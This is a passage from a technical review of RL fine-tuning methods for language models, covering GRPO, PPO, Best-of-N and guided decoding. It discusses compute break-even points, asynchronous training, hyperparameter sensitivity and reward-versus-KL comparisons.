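For a model with P parameters, GRPO takes 2P operations to generate each token of a sampled answer, 2P to score it, 2P to compute the reference model's probability and 6P to update the policy, or 12P in total. PPO's critic adds 2P for predictions and 6P for its own update, bringing the total to 20P. A run of 500 steps, with 1,024 answers of 500 tokens per step, processes 256 million tokens. With 8 billion parameters, that takes about 2.5 × 10^19 operations for GRPO and 4.1 × 10^19 for PPO.

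Best-of-16 writes and scores sixteen answers per query, at 4P operations per token, while the trained model writes one answer at 2P per token. The trained model therefore uses about 2.5 × 10^14 fewer operations per query. These savings offset the compute used for training after roughly 100,000 queries if the model was trained without a critic, or 165,000 if it was trained with one. A service with 10,000 queries a day would reach that point in ten to seventeen days, but a small internal tool might never reach it.

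The example assumes equal-sized models, one pass over each batch, short prompts and a single training run. Model size then cancels out, and so does answer length if it is the same in training and in use. If answers are ten times longer in training than in use, it takes ten times as many queries for the compute saved in use to match the compute used in training.

| Change to the example | Queries, no critic | Queries, with critic |
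|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 165,000 |
| Best-of-4 | 440,000 | 730,000 |
| Best-of-64 | 24,000 | 40,000 |
| Guided decoding, ten scorer calls per token | 310,000 | 510,000 |
| Guided decoding, one scorer call per token | 3.1 million | 5.1 million |
| Ten training runs to find good settings | 1 million | 1.65 million |
| Checker that costs nothing, no reference | 137,000 | 273,000 |
| Writing takes four times as long per operation | 61,000 | 88,000 |

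Making four passes over each batch, as in Huang and colleagues' PPO runs, raises compute from 20P to 56P per token and the break-even point to about 460,000 queries. Iterative tuning uses less compute because it trains on only a few of its samples. If it keeps one answer in eight and trains on that answer twice, it uses 5.5P per sampled token and breaks even at about 45,000 queries for the same number of samples.

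The last row of the table reflects how inefficiently GPUs generate text. To generate one token, a GPU reads all the weights from memory but does little arithmetic with them, so part of its capacity goes unused. Generation accounts for only a sixth of the operations in the GRPO example, but it took about 80% of GRPO's GPU-hours in the terminal-agent experiments of Wei and colleagues, partly because the agents had to wait for their test environments. This inefficiency increases the GPU time of Best-of-N more than that of training, so training saves GPU time overall after fewer responses.

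A lightly used server can reverse this. If the GPU has spare capacity while generating one answer, generating fifteen more at the same time may add little to the bill, so the break-even point comes later. Idle GPUs during training also delay it, because the training bill doubles if they are idle half the time.

Counting operations can also make a critic seem less efficient than it is. PPO does two-thirds more work per token than GRPO here, but in one of Wei and colleagues' agent comparisons it reached the same score in less than half the GPU-hours because it needed fewer samples.

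The comparison is fair only if both options give equally good answers, which is far from certain. In Dong and colleagues' experiment, ten to twelve rounds of tuning did not match the best of 32 samples. The comparison also assumes that the scorer works in everyday use. For example, a checker that compares answers with known solutions can guide training, but it can't select answers to new questions.

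### What has to wait

Best-of-N is the easiest method to run in parallel because its N answers are independent. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) reports that N has little effect on waiting time if there is enough hardware. The user still waits for the longest answer to finish and for the answers to be scored. Values of N from 4 to 128 are practical, but values in the thousands can require dozens or hundreds of GPUs.

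Reward-guided decoding has to wait for a score before it can continue. A 500-token answer needs 500 consecutive scoring rounds if guidance works on single tokens, or 20 if it works on blocks of 25. Candidates within a round and answers to different users can run in parallel, but the rounds for each answer must still run one after another, even with extra GPUs. These waits are one reason PARGS took 31 minutes to write summaries that took the unguided model 2 minutes.

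Iterative tuning can write and score all the answers of a round in parallel, but the next round has to wait for the updated model. Standard PPO and GRPO also wait, because every on-policy method needs answers from the updated model. They wait after each batch, or 500 times in the example above, while Dong and colleagues' model stopped improving after 10 to 12 rounds. Sun and van der Schaar overstate the contrast by listing the wait as a drawback of iterative tuning but not of PPO. The number of answers between updates matters more than the choice among these methods. *Asynchronous On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) addresses the same wait in a form of distillation.

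Waiting for a whole batch to finish wastes GPU capacity because answers vary widely in length. Suppose nine answers in ten take one minute and the tenth takes ten minutes. A batch of 128 will almost certainly include a slow answer, so the batch takes ten minutes to generate, although the average answer takes 1.9. If each answer occupies its own share of a GPU, 81% of that capacity is idle.

In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) measured how long each part of a training step took with a 32-billion-parameter model. Generating answers took 49% of the time with ordinary lengths and 58% with longer reasoning. Earlier measurements they cite range from about 70% to more than 90%.

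### Asynchronous training

Asynchronous training lets writing and updating go on at the same time, usually on separate GPUs:

1. The generation GPUs write answers continuously. They put each finished answer in a queue, together with the probability that each token had when the model chose it.
2. The training GPUs take the next full batch from the queue and update the policy.
3. The software copies the new weights to the generation GPUs, which then continue.

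Systems differ in how they handle unfinished answers in step 3. The Molt framework pauses briefly and continues each answer with the new weights, so one answer can come from several versions of the policy. AReaL, an earlier system, does the same and recomputes the cache, according to *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026). That paper's own system lets each generator finish its current small batch first, which avoids both recomputing the cache and mixing policy versions within an answer. *DORA* (2026) runs several versions of the policy at once so that long answers don't delay the rest.

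Lambert notes another attraction. If the weights need copying less often, it becomes easier to spread one training run over several data centres.

### Stale samples and their correction

By the time the trainer uses an answer, the policy may have changed several times. The number of these updates is the policy lag. A short queue keeps the lag small, and AReaL also limits how many new answers can start. The usual correction for the lag is importance sampling, which weights each token by the same probability ratio as in RAFT++ and PPO. For example, a token whose probability has risen from 0.20 at generation to 0.30 now gets a weight of 1.5.

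The per-token ratio corrects the choice of each token but not the text before it. On the toy prompt, suppose the old policy opens with u 70% of the time and the current one 62%. The second token's ratio corrects the choice between A and C after u, but 70% of the training samples still open with u. Multiplying the ratios of all earlier tokens would correct this too, but the product soon becomes unmanageable. A ratio of 1.01 at each of 1,000 tokens multiplies to about 21,000.

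So most systems limit the damage by leaving out samples that have drifted too far. Hou and colleagues drop single tokens. For mathematics they keep ratios between 0.7 and 6, and for software repairs between 0.2 and 4. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, drop whole answers. For a token with recorded probability p and current probability q, they compute

drift = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

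and reject the answer if its average drift exceeds a threshold. A token that moves from 0.50 to 0.60 has a drift of 0.020, while one that doubles from 0.001 to 0.002 has only 0.0003, although its ratio is larger. The threshold that they recommend as a default is 0.05, but their reported experiments use 0.001 to 0.01.

A short test run is poor evidence that a correction works. In their tests, dropping single tokens led to a collapse near update 1,200. Without any rejection, accuracy stopped rising after about 4,000 updates, while the run that rejected whole answers kept improving. Hou and colleagues found token-level dropping stable, but both results can be right because their runs lasted only about 1,000 steps.

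Other methods make training more tolerant of lag. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) caps the weight of groups in GRPO. VCPO, a method in Gholipour and colleagues' survey, lowers the learning rate when the ratios leave few effective samples. It remained stable with a lag of 128 updates.

Even a fresh sample can differ slightly from what the model being trained would produce, because the generation and training software may calculate different probabilities from the same weights. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few parts of the network, because the two programs may send the same token through different parts. Molt records which parts are used during generation and uses the same ones in training. With this method, the average gap in log-probability stayed below 0.0013 in a short run with the 753-billion-parameter GLM-5.2.

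### Measured speed-ups

Asynchronous training saves a lot of time in most published tests, but how much depends heavily on the comparison. The first four rows below come from Gholipour and colleagues' survey. The others come from the Molt paper, the self-distillation experiments, and *LoongSage* (2026), which presents another training framework.

| System | Speed-up | Model and hardware |
|---|---|---|
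| AReaL | 2.77 times the throughput | 1.5 to 32 billion parameters |
| Laminar | 5.48 times the throughput | 1,024 GPUs |
| LlamaRL | Steps 10.7 times faster | 405 billion parameters, on up to 1,024 GPUs |
| *DORA* | 2.12 times faster overall | 560 billion parameters, 4,096 processors |
| Molt | 2.40 times faster overall | 1.5 billion parameters, 16 GPUs |
| *LoongSage* | Steps 1.35 to 1.40 times faster | 30 billion parameters, 16 GPUs |
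| AsyncOPSD | 1.96 to 2.25 times the throughput | 1.7 to 8 billion parameters |

Some of the spread in speedups comes from the baselines. In the *LoongSage* test, the synchronous version used all 16 GPUs to generate answers and then all 16 to train, so no GPUs sat idle waiting for the other phase. This left asynchronous training less room for improvement than it would have over a system with two separate GPU pools, each idle while the other works. Pausing long answers and resuming them in a later step already made the synchronous version 1.19 times faster. For a small cluster, a speedup of 1.4 to 2.5 times is a more sensible expectation than the largest figures in the table.

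Faster updates are only useful if the model still learns as much from each one. Molt completed 12,000 updates in 68.6 hours, compared with 164.8 hours for synchronous training. At 6,000 updates, average accuracy on five mathematics tests was 48.8% with asynchronous training and 48.9% with synchronous training. Such results are reassuring, but Gholipour and colleagues point out that no two asynchronous methods have been compared at the same lag.

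Other methods save time without using stale samples. RolloutPipe, another system in the survey, passes finished groups to the trainer while the same policy generates the rest, which cut the time from generation to training by 31% to 42%. TLT uses a small model to suggest tokens for the policy to check, which made training 1.7 to 2.1 times faster without changing the distribution of the policy's answers. The gains don't simply multiply when these techniques are combined, because several of them remove the same idle time.

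### Avoiding the wait for a group

Asynchronous GRPO still has to wait for the slowest answer in each group. In the earlier example, where one answer in ten is slow, a fast answer in a group of eight has a 52% chance of waiting for a slow one, and it becomes more stale while it waits.

Hou and colleagues' method, SAO, avoids this wait. It has a critic and samples one answer per prompt, so the trainer can use each answer as soon as it is finished. Hou and colleagues don't report how much time this saves. The critic roughly doubles the memory needed for training.

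The critic also has to keep up with the policy. Hou and colleagues update it twice for every policy update and freeze its attention layers, because they traced unstable gradients to those layers. Accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 97.3% to 95.0% when they updated the critic once instead of twice. It fell to 90.6% when they left all the critic's layers trainable, although that change barely affected the score on the harder BeyondAIME.

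*Li²SAO* (2026) finds that an untrained critic limits SAO early in training. Its method starts with group comparisons and switches to single answers once the critic predicts well. It also finds that the critic's credit assignment helps with long sequences of tool calls but adds little to single-turn reasoning.

FlashREINFORCE also avoids the wait, without a critic, by using one answer per prompt and subtracting the average reward of the whole batch. This baseline ignores a prompt's difficulty, so a right answer to an easy question gets as much credit as one to a hard question. That adds noise but no systematic error. A batch of 128 answers can then cover 128 prompts, instead of 32 prompts with four answers each. Hu, Zhang and colleagues report that the two arrangements learned about equally well for some 4,000 updates in a controlled test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with FlashREINFORCE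 staying within 0.5 percentage points of the group version.

FlashREINFORCE depends on dividing each answer's contribution to the loss by its length. Without this division, every token counts equally, so if half the answers are right and have 500 tokens while the other half are wrong and have 1,500, the wrong answers have three times the total weight of the right ones. In the experiments, this imbalance made answers grow until 45% hit the length limit. Dr. GRPO removed the same division because it encouraged long wrong answers. Whether it is better to divide by length seems to depend on the baseline.

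Hu, Zhang and colleagues did not compare FlashREINFORCE with a method that uses a critic. Their results show that training can avoid the wait without a critic, but Wei and colleagues' agent runs suggest that a critic learns more from a small batch.

### Cutting the cost of each answer

Training a model to imitate Best-of-N removes the running cost altogether. For those who don't want to train, speculative rejection keeps the idea of choosing among many answers but stops weak ones early. Sun and colleagues' algorithm works as follows:

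1. Start far more answers than the GPU could hold at full length.
2. When its memory is nearly full, score the unfinished answers with the reward model.
3. Stop a fixed share of the answers, those with the lowest scores, and continue the rest.
4. Repeat until all the remaining answers are finished, then return the one with the highest score.

If speculative rejection starts 1,000 answers of 500 tokens and stops half of the remaining ones after every 100 tokens, it generates about 194,000 tokens instead of 500,000. In tests on AlpacaFarm, it achieved about the same reward on one GPU as Best-of-N on 16 to 32 GPUs, with similar waiting time. It mainly saves hardware, so a user who already has enough GPUs for Best-of-N probably won't get a faster answer.

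The method relies on a reward model's scores for unfinished text, which can be unreliable. The scores can be less accurate than token-level guidance requires, because the eventual winner only has to avoid the lowest-scoring share at each check. In one example with 1,000 answers, Sun and colleagues scored the first 256 tokens of each. Stopping every answer that scored below the eventual winner at that point would have saved 85.5% of the tokens. This is a potential saving, not the algorithm's actual one, because the winner's early score isn't known in advance.

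Speculative decoding speeds up generation by having a small draft model suggest several tokens, which the large model then checks in one pass. The standard version leaves the large model's answer probabilities unchanged. Speculative decoding is less suited to Best-of-N because it works poorly when the GPU is already generating many answers at once. Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, cite a test in which a modern version of speculative decoding had up to 50% lower throughput than the large model alone at large batch sizes.

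Reward-guided speculative decoding uses a reward model to decide when the large model is needed. The draft model writes a reasoning step, and the software keeps it if the reward model scores it above a threshold. Otherwise the large model writes the step. If the large model has the higher expected reward, the combination is guaranteed only to do no worse than the draft model alone.

Guided speculative inference, the method of Geuter and colleagues, aims for the tilted policy of the large model. At each reasoning step, the draft model writes n candidates, and each one gets an adjusted reward:

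adjusted reward = reward + beta × log( base probability / draft probability )

The software picks a candidate step with probability proportional to exp(adjusted reward/beta), as in soft Best-of-N. The adjustment corrects for steps the draft model writes too often or too rarely. If the large model would write a step twice as often as the draft model does, the step's reward rises by 0.69 × beta. The large model can compute its probabilities for a finished step in one pass, which is much faster than writing the step. If the chosen candidate's adjusted reward is below a threshold, the large model writes n candidates of its own and the software picks from those.

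Geuter and colleagues tested this method on mathematics and science questions, with draft models of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters and large models of 7 and 14 billion. It was more accurate than both reward-guided speculative decoding and soft Best-of-N with the draft model. In some settings it also beat soft Best-of-N with the large model, and it cut latency by up to 28%. But it needs three models in memory, and in the experiments each had its own GPU.

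The guarantee that the method stays close to the tilted policy covers the version without the threshold and can require many samples. With rewards between 0 and 1, a beta of 0.5 and a draft model moderately different from the base model (a chi-squared divergence of 1), about 1,030 candidates per step are enough to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 nats. The case for using the method therefore rests on its measured accuracy and speed, which both depend on how often the large model has to step in. That rate is worth measuring on the prompts the method will face.

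## Settings that need tuning, and how much they matter

Tuning adds to the work a method requires, especially when every trial is a new training run. Every method has settings to tune, though Sun and van der Schaar call only PPO sensitive to them. The work needed to try a new value varies greatly.

| Method | Setting | Example values | To change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | N | 4 to 128 | Per query |
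| Best-of-N | Temperature | 1.0 | Per query |
| Guided decoding | k, candidate tokens per step | 10 | Per query |
| Guided decoding | beta | 0.67 | Per query, unless the scorer was trained for one beta |
| Guided decoding | Block length | One token to one sentence | Per query |
| Iterative tuning | n, answers per prompt | 4 to 32 | New run |
| Iterative tuning | Learning rate | 10^−6 | New run |
| Iterative tuning | Number of rounds | 10 to 12 | Continue the run, or load an earlier checkpoint |
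| Monte-Carlo | Learning rate | 5 × 10^−7 to 10^−6 | New run |
| Monte-Carlo | Batch size | 512 to 8,192 answers | New run |
| Monte-Carlo | Clipping range | 0.8 to 1.2, or 0.8 to 1.28 | New run |
| Monte-Carlo | beta | 0 in many reasoning runs | New run |
| Monte-Carlo | Group size | 8 to 16 | New run |
| PPO | Learning rate, batch size, clipping range, beta | 3 × 10^−6, 512, 0.8 to 1.2, 0.05 | New run |
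| PPO | GAE lambda | 0.95 for short answers, above 0.99 for long ones | New run |
| PPO | Critic's learning rate | 3 to 10 times the policy's | New run |
| PPO | Critic pretraining | 30 to 100 steps | New run |

The values come from published experiments and are starting points at best. Testing every combination of three values per setting would take 243 runs for a Monte-Carlo method and 2,187 for PPO, so developers have to copy most values from earlier work and tune only a few.

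"Sensitive" can mean that results change with a setting, with the random seed, or between two programs that supposedly implement the same algorithm. We cover seeds first because a difference between two settings is hard to interpret until we know how much results vary between runs that differ only in their seed.

### Variation between identical runs

Large, stable training runs can be quite repeatable. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics three times with their ScaleRL recipe. The pass rate each run was approaching varied by at most ±0.015, and they treat differences below 0.02 as noise. For reinforcement learning on code, *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports standard deviations across three seeds of at most 0.5 percentage points for a 32-billion-parameter model and about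 0.7 to 1.0 for a 7-billion-parameter one.

Other runs vary far more. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three LoRA fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model, identical except for the seed, that scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. That spread was larger than the effect of any data or recipe change in the same project. In the weakest run, the model left out the required answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% in the others, so much of the gap may be due to formatting. Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model using PPO with four seeds and otherwise identical settings, and two of the runs collapsed into unreadable summaries. The seeds also changed the supervised model and the reward model, so PPO may not be the only cause.

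Testing also adds noise, even when the model stays the same. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, evaluated nine small models 20 times each without retraining them. Single-answer accuracy varied by 5 to 15 percentage points between random seeds, with the largest variation on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. Changing the temperature moved accuracy by up to 15 points, and changing the hardware moved it by up to 8. The researchers recommend averaging at least ten runs.

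Even ten runs leave a lot of uncertainty on such a small test. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 30 problems, the standard deviation is 9 points for one run and 3 for the average of ten. The difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of 4 points, so a real improvement of 2 points would be hard to distinguish from noise.

Searching for good settings inflates the best score, because the search picks out lucky results. If ten settings are equally good and each measured score has a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of the ten will look about 1.5 points better than average. The simplest protection is to repeat the winning run with a new seed.

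### Implementation details

Two PPO programs with the same settings can behave differently. Huang and colleagues list more than 20 implementation details that their reproduction of OpenAI's summarisation work depended on. For example, they switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, because it changes token probabilities and so moves PPO's ratio away from 1 before any update. They gave a fixed score of −1 to answers without an end marker, since the reward model had learned to score only text that ends with one. They also used separate tokens for padding and for the end of an answer. Many programs use one token for both and ignore that token during training, so the model never learns to end its answers.

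*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) tested common PPO tricks one by one on a 7-billion-parameter model. Dividing rewards by their running standard deviation made no real difference. Several other tricks delayed the model's collapse into repetitive answers, but only a penalty on KL divergence or entropy gave lasting stability. The open-source training framework described in *OpenRLHF* (2024) builds much of this experience into its default settings.

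Later work kept some of the early advice and dropped the rest:

| Early advice | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Start the critic as a copy of the reward model | Contributed to collapse on long answers when the critic had no pretraining |
| Train the critic before the policy | Confirmed, and the most important repair for long answers |
| Give the critic a higher learning rate | Still in use; a 2026 study used ten times the policy's rate |
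| Use a GAE lambda of 0.95 | Dropped for long answers |
| Normalise the advantages | Little effect in large GRPO-style runs; harmful in PPO once the policy has nearly mastered its prompts |
| Keep a KL penalty | Depends on the difficulty of the prompts |

The last row comes from *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which used about 120,000 GPU-hours to study how to divide a sampling budget in GRPO. On problems that the base model solved 30% to 60% of the time, combining a KL penalty with an entropy bonus gave the highest reward. On problems it solved at most 6% of the time, the same two terms destabilised training, and removing both worked better. One likely reason is that the entropy bonus pushes the model towards longer and more random answers when rewards are too rare to counteract this.

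Critic-free methods also depend on implementation details that are easy to miss. Khatri and colleagues raised the pass-rate ceiling of a GRPO-style run from 0.52 to 0.61 by computing the model's final layer in 32-bit precision, which reduces the mismatch between generation and training software. The gain is more than four times their noise margin, yet a paper that listed only the usual settings would omit this change.

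But the same fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once Khatri and colleagues had combined it with their other improvements. When they undid the improvements one at a time, each version's ceiling stayed within the noise margin, although most versions learned less efficiently. A recipe with several safeguards can still work without any one of them, so it is hard to say how much a single detail matters in general.

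### Learning rate and batch size

The learning rate and the batch size need to change together. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, tested a simple rule for the Adam optimiser:

new learning rate = old learning rate × √(new batch size / old batch size)

The learning rate doubles when the batch size quadruples. The experiments measured how long a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained with GRPO, took to reach about 77% on two years of AIME problems. Every run used the same hardware and eight answers per prompt.

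| Answers per update | Learning rate (× 10^−6) | Total answers needed | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.7 | 102,000 | 13.6 |
| 1,024 | 1.0 | 123,000 | 11.9 |
| 2,048 | 1.4 | 123,000 | 9.5 |
| 8,192 | 2.8 | 123,000 | 8.4 |
| 16,384 | 4.0 | 197,000 | 14.7 |
| 2,048, rate not adjusted | 1.0 | 205,000 | 16.9 |

From 512 to 8,192 answers per update, the model learned about equally well from each answer. Larger batches took less time because GPUs are more efficient when they generate many answers at once. Beyond that range, the extra answers added little to each update. In the last row, doubling the batch without adjusting the learning rate, a common mistake, made training 42% slower than the original 1,024-answer run. The counts are coarse because Li and colleagues tested the model only at intervals. The run with 16,384 answers per update had already reached 79.6% when they recorded it, so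 its true penalty is probably smaller than the table shows.

Cheng and colleagues reached the same rule independently. At 8,192 answers per update, training with it was faster than with a constant learning rate, and it avoided the instability caused by scaling the rate in direct proportion to batch size. In Li and colleagues' PPO runs, the rule held from 256 to 2,048 answers per update but not at 4,096. The critic's gradients barely became steadier as the batch grew, so the critic may need a separate rule.

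The best batch size depends on how long the full run will last, so a developer who relies on a short trial can still choose the wrong one. Khatri and colleagues found that increasing the batch size from 768 to 2,048 raised the performance ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645, but also raised the compute needed to reach half the total gain from about 2,500 to 10,900 GPU-hours. A developer who compared the two after 2,000 GPU-hours would have chosen the smaller batch.

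### Sensitivity without a critic

Removing the critic eliminates the need to tune GAE lambda, the critic's learning rate and its pretraining. It adds group size as a setting and makes normalisation and prompt filtering matter more. Are these as hard to tune as the critic was?

The method of normalising advantages mostly doesn't matter. Khatri and colleagues got similar results whether they divided advantages by the standard deviation of each group, by that of the whole batch, or not at all.

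Prompt filtering matters more. Xiong and colleagues brought plain REINFORCE level with GRPO just by dropping every prompt whose answers were all right or all wrong, reaching 56.4% with the Qwen model and 28.5% with the LLaMA model. Khatri and colleagues reached a higher ceiling by leaving groups whose answers all earned the same reward out of the loss, and again by permanently removing prompts once the model solved them at least 90% of the time.

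Studies disagree on how much group size matters, probably mainly because only some held the total number of answers per update constant. In Cheng and colleagues' sensitivity test, larger groups also meant larger batches, and the groups were as large as several hundred answers. Varying the group size changed the reward by 9.2% on the easier problems and 3.1% on the hard ones, while varying the number of problems per batch changed it by 1.9% and 2.2%. Li and colleagues and Khatri and colleagues held the total constant, so larger groups meant fewer prompts. Li and colleagues saw almost no difference between groups of 8 and 16, and Khatri and colleagues saw little between 8 and 32.

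The best group size also depends on the budget. Training with small groups improved results quickly and then levelled off, while larger groups kept improving them for longer. The best size eventually reached 512 with 6,000 easier problems, but stopped at 256 with 500 problems, where larger groups led to overfitting. Cheng and colleagues suggest that larger groups help because updates for one problem can undo progress on another, and more answers per problem spread the improvement more evenly.

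The clipping range affects methods with and without a critic. In Khatri and colleagues' tests of DAPO, raising the upper clipping limit first raised the performance ceiling and then lowered it, so training longer could not make up for a badly chosen limit. They prefer CISPO, a loss function that caps each token's weight but never removes the token from the update. Changing its cap from 4 to 5 or 8 made no significant difference, so choosing a less sensitive loss function may save more work than tuning a sensitive one.

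Overall, removing the critic makes training less sensitive to its settings. A badly initialised critic took VAPO's score from 60% to 11%, whereas the wrong filter or group size usually lowers a score by a few points. But critic-free runs can also fail completely. Khatri and colleagues' GRPO run became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as a growing share of answers hit the length limit.

### The strength of guidance

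In reward-guided decoding, a smaller beta gives the scorer more influence, and too much influence makes the text less fluent. Suppose a nonsensical token scores 2 points higher than a sensible one but is 1,000 times less likely under the base model. Guidance multiplies the nonsensical token's probability, relative to the sensible one's, by exp(2/beta). At a beta of 0.67, this factor is about 20, and the sensible token remains 50 times more likely. At 0.2, the factor is about 22,000, and the nonsensical token becomes 22 times more likely.

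A small k would usually exclude such a token, so a low beta is riskier with a large k. Guiding generation sentence by sentence is also less likely to harm fluency, because the base model writes each candidate sentence without interference.

A smaller beta also magnifies the scorer's errors. In Rohatgi and colleagues' example, the scorer overrates one token by 10%. Halving beta with the same error in the score would raise that to 21%, and the token's share of the text would rise from 52.4% to 54.8%, when it should be 50%.

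Lin and Zhang tested a strong form of interference, SEA, which uses the reward model's gradients to change next-token scores directly, and found that it often produced incoherent text. A Gemini judge rated SEA's helpfulness at 7.34, compared with 8.03 for the unguided model and 8.12 for ordinary token-level guidance. Yet SEA raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 44.1% to 49.9%. These experiments don't isolate beta, but they show that multiple-choice accuracy can improve while the writing gets worse, which tuning beta on accuracy alone would miss.

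### A tuning order for each method

Tuning any of these methods requires a set of prompts kept out of training, a judge independent of the reward model, and repeated runs to estimate the noise.

| Method | Set first | Then adjust | Watch | Stop when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | The scorer | Temperature and N together | Number of distinct answers; how often the scorer misses a right one | Doubling N gains less than the noise |
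| Guided decoding | The scorer and block length | beta, from large to small, then k | The text's probability under the base model; repetition | The judge's ratings stop rising |
| Iterative tuning | n, so that most prompts yield a good answer | Learning rate | Entropy, pass@k, prompts never solved | The judge's ratings level off or pass@k falls |
| Monte-Carlo | Prompt difficulty and batch size | Learning rate, group size, then clipping | Groups with equal rewards, entropy, answers cut off | Held-out scores level off or fall |
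| PPO | Critic pretraining and GAE lambda | Learning rates and batch size, then beta | Explained variance, KL divergence, answer length | Held-out scores level off or fall |

For guided decoding, a reasonable first value for beta is the typical difference between the scores of competing candidates. Halving it repeatedly covers a wide range in a few tests, which require no training unless the scorer works for only one beta.

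For training, developers can narrow the range of beta before the first run. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that samples from the base model are enough to estimate what an ideal method would achieve. For each prompt, draw some answers, score them, and give answer i the weight wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/beta). Then

expected reward = Σ rᵢwᵢ / Σ wᵢ

KL = expected reward / beta − log(average weight)

Repeating the calculation for several values of beta takes no new samples and shows which values would barely improve the reward and which would move the policy very far. Real training usually falls short of the ideal result that the calculation estimates. The KL estimate from n samples can't exceed log n, or 4.2 nats with 64 samples, so the method is unreliable for very small values of beta.

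For GRPO, Cheng and colleagues recommend first choosing the group size according to the total budget, then using the smallest number of problems per batch that keeps training stable, and using the rest of the budget for more updates. One can then follow Li and colleagues' procedure, which is to adjust the learning rate for each candidate batch size, check that the model still learns as much from each answer, and choose the batch size that reaches the target soonest.

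During training, the reward and the loss are poor indicators of declining answer quality. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, both looked normal while human and GPT-4 judges found the answers getting worse. Rising KL divergence, longer answers and unusually predictable text were better warning signs. For reasoning models, the share of answers cut off at the length limit also helps to detect instability. Khatri and colleagues' runs usually became unstable when this share reached 10% to 15%. It stayed below 5% for most of their stable 8-billion-parameter runs.

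To decide when to stop, a developer needs to forecast what further training would add. Khatri and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve to the held-out pass rate, and in their largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours accurately predicted the result at 100,000. However, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that most runs end long before the curve flattens, so a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits just as well. In mathematics, such forecasts were reliable up to about twice the compute already used, but they were less reliable for code and planning. A developer can therefore forecast the gain from doubling the run's compute and stop if it is smaller than the noise between seeds.

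## Reward gained, and what happens when the reward model is wrong

Comparing methods at equal KL divergence shows how far each one falls short of the tilted policy, but checking whether the reward model defined a good target requires a judge other than the reward model.

### What a comparison at equal KL leaves out

Any method can get more reward by moving further from the base model, so comparing final rewards favours the run that moved furthest. Researchers therefore plot reward against KL divergence and compare the curves at the same KL. The tilted policies form the highest possible curve, and a method's vertical distance below it is the additional reward that was possible at the same KL.

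The comparison does not include computation. Best-of-N needs about 19 answers per prompt to move 2 nats from the base model, about 150 to move 4 nats, about 1,100 to move 6 and about 8,100 to move 8. These figures come from the formula for its KL divergence. A trained model generates one answer per prompt, however far it has moved from the base model.

KL is also a poor measure of harm. A policy that gives a disastrous answer 1% of the time can be as little as 0.08 nats from a base model that gives it one time in a million. And because KL is averaged over the test prompts, it doesn't measure changes on other prompts.

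*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) raises a more basic objection to using KL divergence to compare how strongly different methods have optimised. Some changes to a policy increase its KL divergence without affecting the reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot. Gao, Schulman and Hilton conclude that KL still works well for tracking one method over time.

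### How close each method comes to the limit

Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured the gap between four methods and the theoretical limit. They estimated the limit by reweighting samples from the base model, using 10,000 answers per prompt and values of beta from 0.01 to 10.

They did this for two tasks. In the first, Pythia-1B summarised Reddit posts from TL;DR. In the second, Zephyr-7B had to respond safely to BeaverTails prompts, which try to draw out harmful answers. For PPO, GRPO and DPO, they tried roughly 15 combinations of beta, learning rate, batch size and other settings per task. The table shows the largest gain in reward within the KL range the limit covers, which extends to 9.14 nats for BeaverTails and 7.96 for TL;DR.

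| Method | BeaverTails: best | Share of limit | All runs | TL;DR: best | Share of limit | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 2.764 | 100% | | 0.387 | 100% | |
| Best-of-N | 2.722 | 98% | | 0.385 | 99% | |
| GRPO | 2.117 | 77% | 1.89 to 2.12 | 0.282 | 73% | 0.18 to 0.28 |
| PPO | 2.084 | 75% | 0.92 to 2.08 | 0.214 | 55% | 0.01 to 0.21 |
| DPO | 1.690 | 61% | 0.51 to 1.69 | 0.218 | 56% | 0.04 to 0.22 |

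These maxima can occur at different KL divergences, but the full curves show the same pattern. Best-of-N lay on or near the limit throughout, and the trained models were well below it at every KL tested. PPO's results varied much more between settings than GRPO's, which fits its reputation for being sensitive, but the two sweeps varied different settings, so this isn't a clean comparison of sensitivity. The two best PPO runs on TL;DR were so noisy that Monteiro Paes and colleagues left them out of their main chart. Without them, PPO's best gain is 0.187, or 48% of the limit.

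They also repeated PPO and GRPO with five random seeds and measured the area under each curve of reward against KL. On BeaverTails, the area ranged from 4.8 to 5.1 for PPO and from 3.8 to 4.2 for GRPO. On TL;DR, it ranged from 1.7 to 2.4 for PPO and from 1.3 to 2.0 for GRPO. PPO had the larger area with every seed on both tasks, but GRPO had the higher maximum in the sweep, so which is better depends on the measure.

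These areas can't be compared directly with the maxima. An area of 2.4 over 7.96 nats would mean an average gain of 0.30, which is higher than the maximum gain of any PPO run in the sweep, so the areas probably cover a wider range of KL. There are no areas for Best-of-N or the limit. The trained models' results were fairly stable across the repeats, especially on BeaverTails, but the repeats don't include a new measurement of the gap.

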